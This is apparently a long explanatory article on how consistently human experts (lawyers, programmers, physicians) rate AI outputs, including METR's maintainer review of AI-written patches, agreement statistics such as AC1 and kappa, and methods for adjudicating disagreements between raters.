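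AC1 = (0.923 − 0.077) / (1 − 0.077) = 0.92

Kappa for the same two raters would be 0. A grader that gave every statement a 3 would have an even higher AC1, about 0.96, against a real rater. OLMo and Saul, two of the three models that Xu and colleagues tested as graders, did give every statement the maximum score.

The same explanation doesn't work for every quality. The overall scores averaged 2.50 with a standard deviation of 0.60, which implies roughly 56% 3s, 39% 2s and 5% 1s. Two raters who assigned scores at random in those proportions would have an AC1 of only about 0.27. To reach 0.96 on the overall score, the two raters would have to give the same score to about 97 of every 100 statements, which would be remarkable. A single AC1 for the whole form can't show whether the raters agreed on the hard judgments or mainly on the easy ones.

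A statement of law must have an "object" as one of its basic parts, meaning that it states a norm rather than a fact. Xu and colleagues name this requirement as a significant source of disagreement among the raters, perhaps because legal norms come in several kinds. All five statements that the raters found invalid failed to meet it.

The raters' scores do contain information. Their overall scores were higher for statements from well-known cases (2.66) than for those from recent ones (2.35), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-OSS was the only model grader whose scores varied, and they did not differ significantly between the two groups. Its AC1 with each rater was still above 0.9, so a developer who looked only at AC1 would have missed this discrepancy.

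### One legal point at a time

*LeMAJ* (2025), a method for evaluating legal answers, splits each answer into separate legal points, which lawyers judge individually. Agreement between lawyers rose by 11% about correctness, but hardly at all about relevance.

The difference makes sense. Suppose a client asks when she can end a lease, and the model's answer contains four points: the notice period, the form the notice must take, the penalty for leaving early and the rules on subletting. A lawyer can check each point against the lease separately. If the notice period is wrong, the lawyer can mark that point wrong without deciding how much it spoils the whole answer. But whether subletting is relevant depends on what the client wants, and seeing that point on its own doesn't help the lawyer work that out. As with yes-or-no medical rubrics, narrower questions help most when the rater can find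 the answer in the text.

### Unsettled law or different marking standards?

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 3 experts with law degrees | 50 exam answers, against a reference answer | 0–10 | correlation 0.70, weighted κ 0.49 |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | 2 licensed lawyers | 435 bar exam answers, against a reference answer | three marks, 1–10 | α 0.74 |
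| Marino and colleagues | 2 attorneys, 3 law graduates and 1 student, 3 per excerpt | whether 120 fictional AI systems comply with the AI Act | 1–5 | α 0.65 |
| Beauchemin and colleagues | 5 law students | whether 297 simplified passages keep their legal meaning | 1–10 | 26% exact, α 0.10 |
| Xu and colleagues | law student and research assistant with a law PhD | 100 statements of legal rules | parts present or absent, then 1–3 | AC1 0.96 |

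Two lawyers can give the same answer different marks because the law is unsettled and they reach different legal conclusions from the same facts. They can also agree on the law and on what the answer got right, but have different standards for what earns a 5 or a 7. A developer would want to know which has happened, because clearer instructions can bring marking standards closer together. When the courts have left a legal question open, instructions can only specify which view the raters should adopt.

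In the exam studies, most of the disagreement is probably not about unsettled law, because experts award marks according to a reference answer. One Zurich question concerns a contract between two parties in Switzerland and one in France. Whether Switzerland's statute on international arbitration applies to a dispute between the two Swiss parties depends on whether everyone who signed the contract counts or only the parties to the dispute. The reference answer adopts the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's view that only the parties to the dispute count, and notes that this view is contested. An expert who prefers the other view can still give marks for what the reference answer contains. The expert's own view of the law matters mainly when judging whether something a model adds beyond the reference answer is sound.

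The AI Act study is harder to interpret. The constant bias of the two unusual raters looks like a difference in marking standards. Unsettled law would be expected to cause disagreement about particular articles, and the raters did disagree most about those on data governance and on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But unsettled law can also cause a constant bias. If a law requires measures to be "appropriate" and no court has said what that means, a lawyer with a demanding view of the word will give low scores on every article that uses it.

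In one published example, a traffic-safety system had been trained mostly on data about wealthy city centres and, according to its documentation, underestimated hazards in the suburbs. All three raters noticed the gap in the data, and they gave the system 2, 3 and 3 for compliance. The rater who gave a 2 explained that the legal article had "few brightline requirements", so it was unclear how bad a system must be to deserve a 1. This rater gave a higher score because the law was unclear, but another might have given a lower one or chosen the middle of the scale for the same reason.

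A panel of two or three people can reveal that one member is stricter than another, but whether its members agree on a single question is weak evidence of whether the law is settled. Like HealthBench's pairs of physicians, three lawyers can agree by luck, and they will do so 25% of the time on a yes-or-no question that divides their profession evenly. If 90% of lawyers agree on the question, three of them will still split 27% of the time. Marino and colleagues also asked their raters to flag excerpts that were hard to assess, but the raters flagged few, so the flags did little to identify open questions.

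A better design would ask each lawyer for the legal conclusion separately from the mark. For the traffic system, the first question could be whether the Act allows a company to sell a system with a known gap in its data if it warns users. The second would be how far this system falls short. Lawyers who answer the first question differently disagree about the law, while those who differ only on the second have different marking standards. Researchers could do some of this with existing data, because the raters in the AI Act study wrote a reason for each of their 360 compliance scores. A researcher could use these reasons to sort the disagreements by whether they concern the rule, the facts or how much a shortcoming should count.

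## How often do programmers agree about the quality of generated code?

Programmers can run tests to check whether code gives the expected result on chosen inputs, so they don't have to judge that themselves. Tests don't show whether another programmer could read the code, whether its design makes later changes easy, or whether it fits the project's conventions, and programmers often disagree about these. When maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed human-written changes that their projects had previously adopted, they accepted only 68%.

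### What tests settle

Tests can miss faults that their author didn't think to check for. For *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), Crupi, Tufano and colleagues inspected 460 programming problems from a benchmark called CoderEval before using them. On nine problems, an empty function passed all the tests. On another 18, a function that only returned a fixed value, such as zero, also passed. On 59, the benchmark's own reference solution failed. The researchers dropped all 86 problems.

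Tests can also fail code that is based on a different reading of an unclear request. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) asked three models for a program that builds an evolutionary tree from DNA, with a similarity score "for each pair of species". Some of the programs also compared each species with itself and failed the test for the scores. The request doesn't rule this out, so a human reviewer might have treated it as a misunderstanding.

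Code that passes its tests does what they check for, which is usually close to what the user wanted, but reviewers have to judge everything else.

### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published a study of whether projects would adopt AI-written code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, and human annotators screened its tests for fairness. For each problem, an AI agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the project's code), and an automated grader runs the tests.

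METR recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which patches to merge into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the grader, and 47 human-written patches that had solved the same kind of problem and that the projects had merged. They worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason. The maintainer also estimated how much progress the patch made towards one that could be merged.

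On average, the share of AI patches that the maintainers accepted was 35 percentage points below the share that passed the grader's tests. Some of their objections were about code quality, such as wordy code or a style that broke the project's rules. Others were about errors the tests had missed, where the patch broke something else or did not solve the problem.

The patches came from agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, the newest using Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these rates may not hold for current agents. The 68% acceptance rate for human patches does not depend on the AI models, so it is more useful for judging how consistent code review is.

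### What the 68% mixes

The figure compares the judgment of the reviewer who first merged a patch with that of the reviewer in the study, but it reflects more than their agreement about the patch's quality. The two were probably different people in many cases, and one may have been stricter. Standards may also have changed since the original merge. A maintainer who rejects an old patch under today's style rules might agree that it was acceptable at the time.

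The setting was artificial as well. Projects normally run automatic checks on every new patch, but these no longer worked on the old versions of the code that METR had to use. The decisions were hypothetical, and the maintainers couldn't discuss a patch with its author and then approve a revised version. Other features of the study probably raised acceptance. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests and asked them not to object to a patch for lacking its own tests. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches from their projects' history.

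Every human patch in the sample had also been accepted once already. A maintainer who accepted 68% of all patches at random would produce the same figure, so it can't be converted to a kappa without a matching set of patches that the projects had rejected. The maintainers were clearly not guessing, because they accepted human patches more often than AI patches that had passed the same tests. But no patch in the main comparison had two reviewers. METR divided the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers. Giving both maintainers the same patches would have measured their agreement directly.

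The missing second ratings also make it hard to compare projects. After METR's correction for noise, the gap between the grader and the maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The gap may be largest for pytest because the project has higher standards, its patches were worse, or its only reviewer was strict.

Most of the rejected human patches were probably close to acceptable. The maintainers judged the average human patch to be 90% of the way to mergeable, and gave about 85% of the patches a score of at least 80%. Since they rejected 32%, at least half of the rejected patches must have scored at least 80%. Two maintainers can agree that a patch solves the problem and still disagree about whether to ask for a clearer variable name before merging it.

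### Dividing by 68%

METR corrects for this inconsistency by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches and 68% of human ones, the model's corrected score is 34/68, or 50%. This is a sound comparison, because the maintainers accepted the model's patches half as often as the human ones. METR also uses the correction to estimate how many patches would be merged "after adjusting for noise", which requires an assumption about the maintainers' errors.

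Suppose that a share g of a model's patches deserves to be merged. Maintainers accept good patches at rate s and bad ones at rate f. Their overall acceptance rate is then

a = g × s + (1 − g) × f

which gives

g = (a − f) / (s − f)

If all the human patches were good, maintainers accept 68% of good patches (s = 0.68). METR's division gives the correct share of patches that are good (g) only if maintainers never accept bad ones (f = 0).

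| Bad patches that maintainers accept | Good patches, if maintainers accept 34% overall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 34% | 0% |

In the last row, maintainers would accept 34% of the model's patches even if none of them were good.

One of METR's side checks suggests that f is low for patches with obvious faults. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automated grader, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. An f of 4% would lower the corrected score only from 50% to 47%. But subtler faults in patches that pass the tests are harder to catch, and METR has no comparable check for those patches. A reviewer who objects to good code when tired may well also miss bugs.

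The calculation also assumes that every human patch deserved to be merged. If maintainers correctly rejected 15% of them for falling short of current standards, the acceptance rate for good patches would be 0.68/0.85, or 80%, and the model's corrected score would be 43%. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected score between 43% and 63%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

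These objections do little to weaken METR's main conclusion that test results overstate how many patches a project would merge. If maintainers accepted bad patches, or if the human patches were substandard, the correction would be too generous to the AI, and the true gap would be larger than the 24 points METR reports after correcting. The main risk in the other direction is that maintainers recognised human patches and accepted them for that reason, which would make the correction too small.

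### Agreement on descriptions of code

Crupi and colleagues had three programmers grade each of 1,163 code summaries from 1 to 5, so their agreement can be measured with an ordinary statistic. Each summary briefly described what a long Java or Python function does, and was written by either one of five language models or the original programmer. The nine graders all had master's degrees in computing, and four also had doctorates in software engineering.

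| Quality | Alpha, Java | Alpha, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Content (does it cover what the code does?) | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Conciseness | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Crupi and colleagues call the agreement "quite high" for all three qualities. By Krippendorff's standard, only the figure for content in Java is high enough to rely on. The figure for content in Python allows tentative conclusions, and the other four are too low even for those.

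Physicians showed a similar pattern, agreeing more on accuracy than on completeness. A judge can check the content of a summary against the code line by line, but whether the summary is concise depends on how much the judge thinks a reader needs to be told.

Another problem with the fluency scale was that grades depended partly on what the judges knew. A 5 meant that the summary was easy to read without specialist knowledge, a 4 that reading it might take some, and a 3 that it was easy for programmers who knew the system. A judge who had worked with databases for ten years might not notice that a summary assumed knowledge of them.

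Agreement was much lower in an earlier collection of summaries, which 226 developers had graded. Crupi and colleagues considered using it but found an alpha of about 0.2 for content. They credit the higher agreement in their own study to clear written guidelines. This is plausible, but they also used newer summaries and a small group of highly qualified judges, so the effect of the guidelines alone is unknown.

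We also can't infer from the high figure for content how well programmers would agree about code. Reviewers can check a summary against the code it describes, but they have no comparable text to check against when they judge whether a program is badly designed.

### Choosing between two programs

Many developers train AI models on choices between two answers, and when the answers are code, both may work. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that solve the same problem but differ in one respect, such as the number of comments or functions. Three experts from a group of 73 rated each pair on a six-point scale, from 0 (strong preference for the first snippet) to 5 (strong preference for the second).

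In one example, both snippets calculate Fibonacci numbers, and the second has a comment on nearly every step. One expert gave it a 5, and the other two gave it a 1 because they preferred the version with few comments.

To join the study, the experts had to identify, without a mistake, which snippet in each of a series of pairs had more comments, more modules or greater complexity. The rating form also told them how the two snippets differed. So they could all see the difference, and they disagreed about what they wanted from code. A snippet on its own belongs to no company or project, and a separate group of 25 programmers told the researchers that such choices depend on the requirements of a company or project.

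The scale has no neutral option by design, which makes some disagreements look worse than they are. An expert who hardly cares about comments must still choose between a 2 (slight preference for the first snippet) and a 3 (slight preference for the second). If two such experts choose differently, weighted kappa counts it as a small disagreement, but a reward model trained on the winner of each pair would receive opposite labels.

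Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, used choices that people had made between two AI outputs while working with AI tools. They had annotators judge 30 examples of each kind of task, then compared the majority's choice with the original user's.

| Task | Majority matched the user | 95% interval | Kappa, if choices were evenly divided |
|---|---|---|---|
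| Completing code as the user types | 83% | 66% to 93% | 0.67 |
| Editing code on instruction | 67% | 49% to 81% | 0.33 |
| Answering in a chat | 70% | 52% to 83% | 0.40 |

The samples are too small to rank the tasks by agreement, and the interval for edits includes the 50% that guessing would produce. Longer outputs don't fully explain the lower figures, because agreement was no better for edits, where the two options typically differed by nine lines, than for chat, where they typically differed by 123.

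A more likely reason is that users knew things the annotators didn't. A programmer who asks for an edit knows what the program is for, which parts will soon change and how colleagues write their code, while an annotator sees the request and some of the surrounding code. HealthBench's physicians had the same difficulty when a prompt left out details about the patient. Agreement between two individual annotators would probably be even lower than these figures, because a majority vote removes some personal quirks.

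Szych and Schwerk asked ten developers to review one complete program from each of their three models and say which they would choose to work with. Six chose Claude Opus 4's, four chose DeepSeek's, and nobody chose GPT-4.1's, so 21 of the 45 possible pairs of developers (47%) made the same choice. Programmers may therefore agree more when asked to filter out poor code than when asked to pick the best of several good programs for training a model.

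The majority's choice also did worse on the tests. Claude's program passed two of the seven, DeepSeek's five and GPT-4.1's four. An automatic quality checker gave all three programs an A for maintainability, but the reviewers criticised GPT-4.1's for its chaotic structure and poor comments. They were sharply divided over whether DeepSeek's code was over-engineered. With ten volunteers and one project, the study can't show how common such disagreements are, but in this case neither the test results nor the automatic grades predicted which code most of the programmers would want to work with.

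### When reviewers know that AI wrote the code

Reviewers may also judge code differently depending on who wrote it. In an online survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people with code review experience how willing they would be to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation. Respondents answered once for human-written changes and once for AI-written changes, assuming both times that the change had passed the project's automatic checks.

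Respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes of every kind. Their willingness dropped most for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Of the 239 respondents, 146 rated the AI version lower, 21 rated it higher and 72 rated both the same.

The survey described kinds of code change without showing any code, so respondents may have imagined worse code when they pictured an AI as the author. The question about AI always came second, and its wording emphasized explanation more. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper bounds on the effect of authorship.

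The published percentages also give a rough estimate of how the label affects agreement. If a share p of reviewers would accept a change, two reviewers chosen at random will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Change | Willing to accept, human author | Willing to accept, AI author | Two reviewers differ, human author | Two reviewers differ, AI author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% | 24% | 39% |
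| Documentation | 85% | 67% | 25% | 44% |
| New tests | 80% | 62% | 33% | 47% |
| Refactoring | 52% | 20% | 50% | 32% |
| Performance | 23% | 12% | 35% | 21% |

Nearly all reviewers would accept a routine change from a human, but they disagree more when the change is labeled as an AI's. For refactoring, the AI label increases agreement, because reviewers are evenly split about a human's work but most want an explanation when the work is an AI's. A panel could therefore agree more once it knew whether a human or an AI wrote the code, without agreeing any more about the code itself.

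Reviewers also have different rules for AI contributions. About 42% of respondents wanted evidence that a known human would maintain the code before they reviewed it, while 19% said they applied the same entry criteria whoever the author was. Reviewers from these two groups could therefore agree on the quality of a patch and still reach opposite decisions about it.

This isn't necessarily prejudice, because automatic checks may not reveal that a refactoring has changed how the code behaves in a rare situation, so it helps to know whether someone understood the change and will fix it later. That is a good reason to consider authorship when deciding whether to merge a patch, but not when grading readability, since the text of the code is the same either way. If a rating form only has raters mark whether a patch is "acceptable", each rater can decide whether that means readable or fit to merge.

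The reasons maintainers give for rejecting AI contributions show the same mixture. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for contributions that maintainers had marked as "slop", or low-value AI output, and found 1,786 in 76 projects. They recorded the reasons maintainers gave, sometimes several for one contribution.

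| Reason | Contributions |
|---|---|
| No reason given | 439 |
| Broke the project's policy on AI | 141 |
| The changes made no sense | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| The changes had no value | 92 |
| Author's profile | 82 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 |
| Failed to build | 42 |

More maintainers objected that a contribution looked AI-generated than that it failed to fix the problem. The contributions had all already been marked as slop, so the counts don't show how maintainers treat AI-written code in general. Two projects also supplied 42% of the cases and more than three-quarters of the cases in which maintainers gave no reason.

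The projects also have different policies. One bans all AI-generated contributions, while another allows them if a human writes the accompanying description. Maintainers of these two projects could give opposite verdicts on the same patch by correctly following their own rules.

How much this matters to an AI developer depends on the raters' task. If they choose between two AI-written programs, any suspicion of AI applies to both and should largely cancel out. It won't cancel out if they grade each program against a pass mark or compare AI code with human code, which is why METR didn't tell its maintainers who wrote the code. Some maintainers may still have guessed, because AI-written code often has a recognisable style.

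## How do panels settle a split?

Developers usually need one label per case to train or test a model, so when raters disagree, someone has to combine their ratings into a single label. Researchers call this adjudication. The panel can vote, average its ratings, ask another expert or discuss the case, and different methods can produce opposite labels from the same ratings.

Suppose three physicians rate the safety of a chatbot's answer from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), and give it a 4, a 4 and a 1.

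| Rule | Final label |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 |
| Median | 4 |
| Mean | 3 |
| Most severe label | 1 |
| Unanimity | none, and the developer discards the case |

The best label depends on why the third physician gave a 1. If she misread the answer, the median is a good choice, because it would be 4 whatever rating she gave. If she noticed that the answer recommends a drug that reacts badly with one the patient already takes, the right label is 1, and a vote discards the only correct rating. The mean is a poor choice in both cases because it labels the answer moderately safe, which none of the physicians believes.

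### When a vote improves accuracy

Voting works when raters make their mistakes on different cases. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, one of them right, and each of three raters is right with probability p = 0.85. The majority is right if all three raters are right or if exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

If three raters are each right on 85% of cases, a majority vote raises accuracy to 94%, and two more raters of the same quality would raise it to 97%. This calculation assumes independent errors, meaning that one rater's mistake on a case doesn't make another's more likely. If all three learned the same outdated guideline and are wrong on the same 15% of cases, the majority is wrong on those cases too.

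Voting can reduce accuracy if most raters get the hard cases wrong. Suppose three raters, judging independently, are each right on all of the easiest three-quarters of cases and on 40% of the rest. Each rater is 85% accurate overall, but their majority vote is right on only 35% of the hard cases.

| Raters' errors | One rater | Majority of three | How often two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all cases equally hard | 85% | 94% | 74.5% |
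| Concentrated in hard cases | 85% | 84% | 88% |
| Identical | 85% | 85% | 100% |

In this example, voting does not improve accuracy on the panels that agree most. High agreement is therefore not evidence that a majority label is more accurate than one rater's verdict.

Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each conversation between a chatbot and a simulated user at risk of suicide, and used the most common rating as the consensus label. Of their 450 sets of three ratings, 113 were two-to-one splits. The published counts of disagreeing pairs imply that in 31 of these splits, the clinicians were divided between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". In each of those 31, the consensus label omits one clinician's opposite view of the chatbot's safety.

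A vote also needs at least three raters, and most HealthBench cases have two. Getting one more rating for every split would add at most about 6,600 marks to the physicians' existing total, an increase of 11%. But the extra mark is useful only if physicians in general lean towards one verdict, because if they are evenly divided, it settles the split by chance.

### How many raters make an average stable?

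For grades on a scale, the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of an average:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the ICC for a single rater, k is the number of raters, and R is the ICC for their average. Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a chosen reliability:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

The clinicians who rated notes and patient answers for MedHELM had a single-rater ICC of about 0.27, so a panel would need about 11 of them for its average rating to reach a reliability of 0.8. The psychiatrists' grades on boundaries had an ICC of 0.087, so the same reliability would require about 42 psychiatrists. Grading all 360 replies on boundaries would then take 15,120 ratings, compared with the 1,080 that the three psychiatrists gave.

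A reliability of 0.8 means that a second panel of the same size from the same profession would produce similar averages, but those averages could still be wrong. The formula treats any pattern the raters share as a real difference between the replies, so if they all overrate long replies, that mistake raises the measured reliability. A larger panel also doesn't settle a dispute about standards, such as the psychiatrists' disagreement over disclaimers.

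### The most severe label

OpenAI applied the strictest rule when it built SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that METR later used in its maintainer study. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and three of them labelled each problem separately. They scored from 0 to 3 how incomplete the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A 2 or 3 meant the problem was unfit for use. In one such problem, the tests required a warning with exact wording that the description never mentioned.

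OpenAI kept the highest of the three scores, so a 2 from one developer was enough to remove a problem. Developers could also flag other serious faults. The filter removed 68.3% of the problems, which OpenAI admits is probably too many. If each developer independently catches 70% of flawed problems and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, removing every problem that at least one of the three flags would eliminate about 97% of the flawed problems and 27% of the good ones.

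| Remove a problem if | Flawed problems removed | Good problems removed |
|---|---|---|
| the only reviewer flags it | 70% | 10% |
| at least two of three flag it | 78% | 3% |
| at least one of three flags it | 97% | 27% |

Losing good problems did little harm here, because OpenAI wanted 500 and about 540 were left. The same rule would do more harm in training data. If a developer labelled an answer unsafe whenever one rater objected, the model would learn to avoid many answers that were fine. Each added rater would also make the labels stricter. Ten raters who each wrongly flag 10% of good answers, independently of one another, would together flag 65% of them.

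Many flawed problems still got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which make up 16% of the whole benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, because of these flaws and because leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

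All three original reviewers must have missed these flaws or considered them minor. In one problem, the tests load a function by a name that the description doesn't give, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. A reviewer who already knows the official solution could easily overlook this. The engineers in the audit had a useful clue, because a capable model had repeatedly failed each problem. The second check also let OpenAI follow up one engineer's suspicion without automatically counting it as a flaw.

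### Dropping contested cases

A unanimity rule keeps only the cases on which the whole panel agrees. If split cases are harder for models, dropping them raises scores. For example, at HealthBench's split rate of 22.5%, a model that matched the final label on 90% of unanimous cases and 50% of split cases would score 81% overall. It would score 90% if the developer removed the split cases.

Dropping the cases on which physicians split also changes what the benchmark tests. HealthBench's physicians split more often when a prompt lacked important information. If OpenAI removed every split case from the 8,526 labelled for uncertainty, the share with missing or unclear information would fall from 40% to 36%. That would leave fewer cases that test whether a chatbot asks the right question.

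HealthBench's makers used consensus at an earlier stage, when physicians selected the 34 criteria that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. A subset called HealthBench Consensus contains the 3,671 conversations to which at least one of these criteria applies. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) recommends it for checking a model's behaviour against physician consensus. That consensus covers what a good answer should do, such as sending a patient to the emergency department when necessary, but the physicians split in 22.5% of cases on whether a particular answer did it.

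### Asking another expert

Philipp and colleagues settled physicians' splits over models' answers to German medical flashcards by adding another physician. Two physicians marked the five answers to each of 3,600 questions. If any answer lacked a majority, a tenth physician marked all five without discussing them with the others. This settled 2,537 of the 2,770 unresolved answers (91.6%). Across the whole benchmark, the researchers left 374 of 19,000 answers (2.0%) without a label.

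The success rate is high mostly because any verdict from a third physician breaks a tie between two. One person therefore decided about 14% of the labels for these questions, and if that person was unusually strict, so are those labels. Some labels have even less support, because Philipp and colleagues ignored abstentions when they counted votes. If one of the first two physicians abstained, the other's verdict alone counted as the consensus. This would explain why 120 answers became ties only after the tenth physician had marked them.

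Other researchers let a senior specialist decide. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested AI on the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. A senior haematologist reviewed the disagreements between two annotators, using the same records they had seen. If the haematologist abstained, the researchers dropped the question. The haematologist also classified disagreements as clinically insignificant if one annotator had made a mistake that would not change a treatment decision, and clinically significant if the two conclusions called for different care. These classifications, which a vote does not provide, are a good guide for developers to which splits deserve more work.

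In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections and divided them into short sections. Annotators, who included medical professionals, students and AI researchers, marked the sections they thought contained factual errors. GPT-5 did the same. Adjudicators with medical expertise then reviewed 834 sections. The annotators had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5 on 95% of these.

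Two of these adjudicators judged each of 114 sections. They agreed on 81%, but their alpha was only 0.05 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.27). Both found an error in 90 sections, only one did in 22, and neither did in 2. They therefore agreed on only 2 of the 24 sections that either of them judged free of errors. Alpha is low partly because most of the sections contained errors. But an adjudicator's main task is to separate real errors from false alarms, and these adjudicators hardly agreed on which were false alarms.

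The adjudicator's background also affects the labels. Cecil and Freedman hired fact-checkers too, who looked for published evidence. The fact-checkers' verdicts matched the medical adjudicators' 73% of the time on average, so replacing one group with the other would change about a quarter of the labels.

An adjudicator who reviews only splits will miss any mistake that all the raters made. In 389 of the 834 sections, only GPT-5 had reported an error. Without the model, those sections would have kept the label "no error" without review. Individual annotators had found only about a fifth of the errors in the final labels. Some of this gap arose because the adjudicators sometimes counted missing information or a bad citation as an error, which the instructions did not ask annotators to do.

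### Weighting raters by accuracy

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method of weighting raters in 1979, using anaesthetists' assessments of patients as their example. It estimates the raters' accuracy and the right labels together, in four steps:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a provisional label.
2. Compare each rater's verdicts with the provisional labels to estimate how often that rater makes each kind of mistake.
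3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every case.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe. Raters A and B each miss 40% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, while rater C misses 10% and wrongly flags 2%. A and B call an answer safe, and C calls it unsafe. The method compares how likely these three verdicts are under each label:

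unsafe: 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.0288

safe: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0130

The probability that the answer is unsafe is 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0130), or 69%, so C's rating overrides the majority's. If C wrongly flagged 10% of safe answers, as A and B do, the probability would be 31%.

The method's weakness is that it estimates accuracy from the raters' own verdicts. It assumes that their errors are independent given the true label. If A and B both overlook drug interactions, they will agree on those answers, and the method may score C as raising too many false alarms. It could score a minority school of thought as inaccurate for the same reason. It also needs raters with many cases in common, and works poorly with only two verdicts per case.

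Cases with known answers provide a check that doesn't depend on the panel. Before the screening for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's engineers carefully labelled 50 coding problems, which they used to test applicants. This is a crude form of weighting, because developers who fail the test get no vote. It helps only to the extent that the engineers' labels are correct.

### Discussion

Discussion allows a single dissenter to persuade the rest of the panel. The physician who gave a 1 could tell her colleagues about the drug interaction, and they might then lower their own ratings. Experiments with online workers have found that exchanging reasons can improve accuracy more than combining votes does on tasks with a known answer.

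Some disagreements end once one rater points out a fact that the others missed, but others are irresolvable because the raters understand one another's reasons and still disagree. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) investigated why some disagreements persist among experts in sleep staging, which means dividing a recording of a night's sleep into stages such as deep sleep. The study covered 36 experts and 4,543 adjudicated cases, according to a seminar notice from the University of Waterloo.

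The factors that made experts disagree at first also affected whether they could settle the disagreement, but not in the same way. The kinds of case that split experts most often may therefore not be the ones that discussion fails to resolve, which is a reason to try discussion before dropping contested cases. It also helps to give raters more context when a case is unclear, and to have them discuss it when they understand it but judge it differently.

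Schaekermann and colleagues also found evidence that structured adjudication can significantly change measurements that matter for treatment. The changed measurements aren't necessarily more accurate, since the final sleep stages also come from experts' judgment.

The panel's arguments can be useful even after it has settled the label. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with ten non-specialist eye care professionals. Some learned only which difficult images they had labelled wrongly, while others also saw the discussions in which experts had settled those cases. Those who saw the discussions understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis significantly better. A developer could use such discussions to train new raters or to clarify the rubric.

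### Does the senior voice prevail?

Raters may also change their verdicts because they defer to a senior colleague or don't want to hold up the meeting. The final record would show one agreed label, just as it would if they had been persuaded. When a senior haematologist rules on a split, that person's influence is at least visible.

There is some evidence that others' opinions sway adjudicators, but none that seniority does. Cecil and Freedman had medical adjudicators judge each section alone and then read the comments of the annotators and GPT-5. Some who had first seen no error, or had said they needed to look something up, then decided there was one. The comments probably drew their attention to real mistakes, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive comment could also have misled them.

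Panel members can agree with their senior colleague without deferring to them. In the suicide-risk study, each panel had one psychologist, whom Bentley and colleagues treated as the expert, and two counselors or family therapists. The psychologist dissented in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits, compared with about 38 if all three members had been equally likely to dissent. If the panels had discussed the conversations before rating them, this would have looked like deference. But the clinicians rated them independently, so the psychologists could not have persuaded the others, except perhaps during the earlier training. The psychologists may instead have applied the rubric more consistently.

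A developer could test for deference by recording private ratings before and after discussion, and including some cases with known answers. If junior raters move towards the senior rater only when the senior rater is right, discussion is improving their ratings. If they also move when the senior rater is wrong, they are deferring, and the developer is in effect getting only the senior rater's opinion.

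### Anonymous rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to reduce the influence of rank and personality. Each expert answers a questionnaire privately. An organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually with reasons, and the experts answer again. The process ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the answers stop changing.

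Even when opinions are anonymous, panelists can still see how many people hold each one. A physician who gave a 1 and learns that everyone else gave a 4 may move towards the group without having heard a good argument. Greater agreement in the second round can therefore reflect either learning or conformity, so panelists' reasons for their ratings are an important part of the summary.

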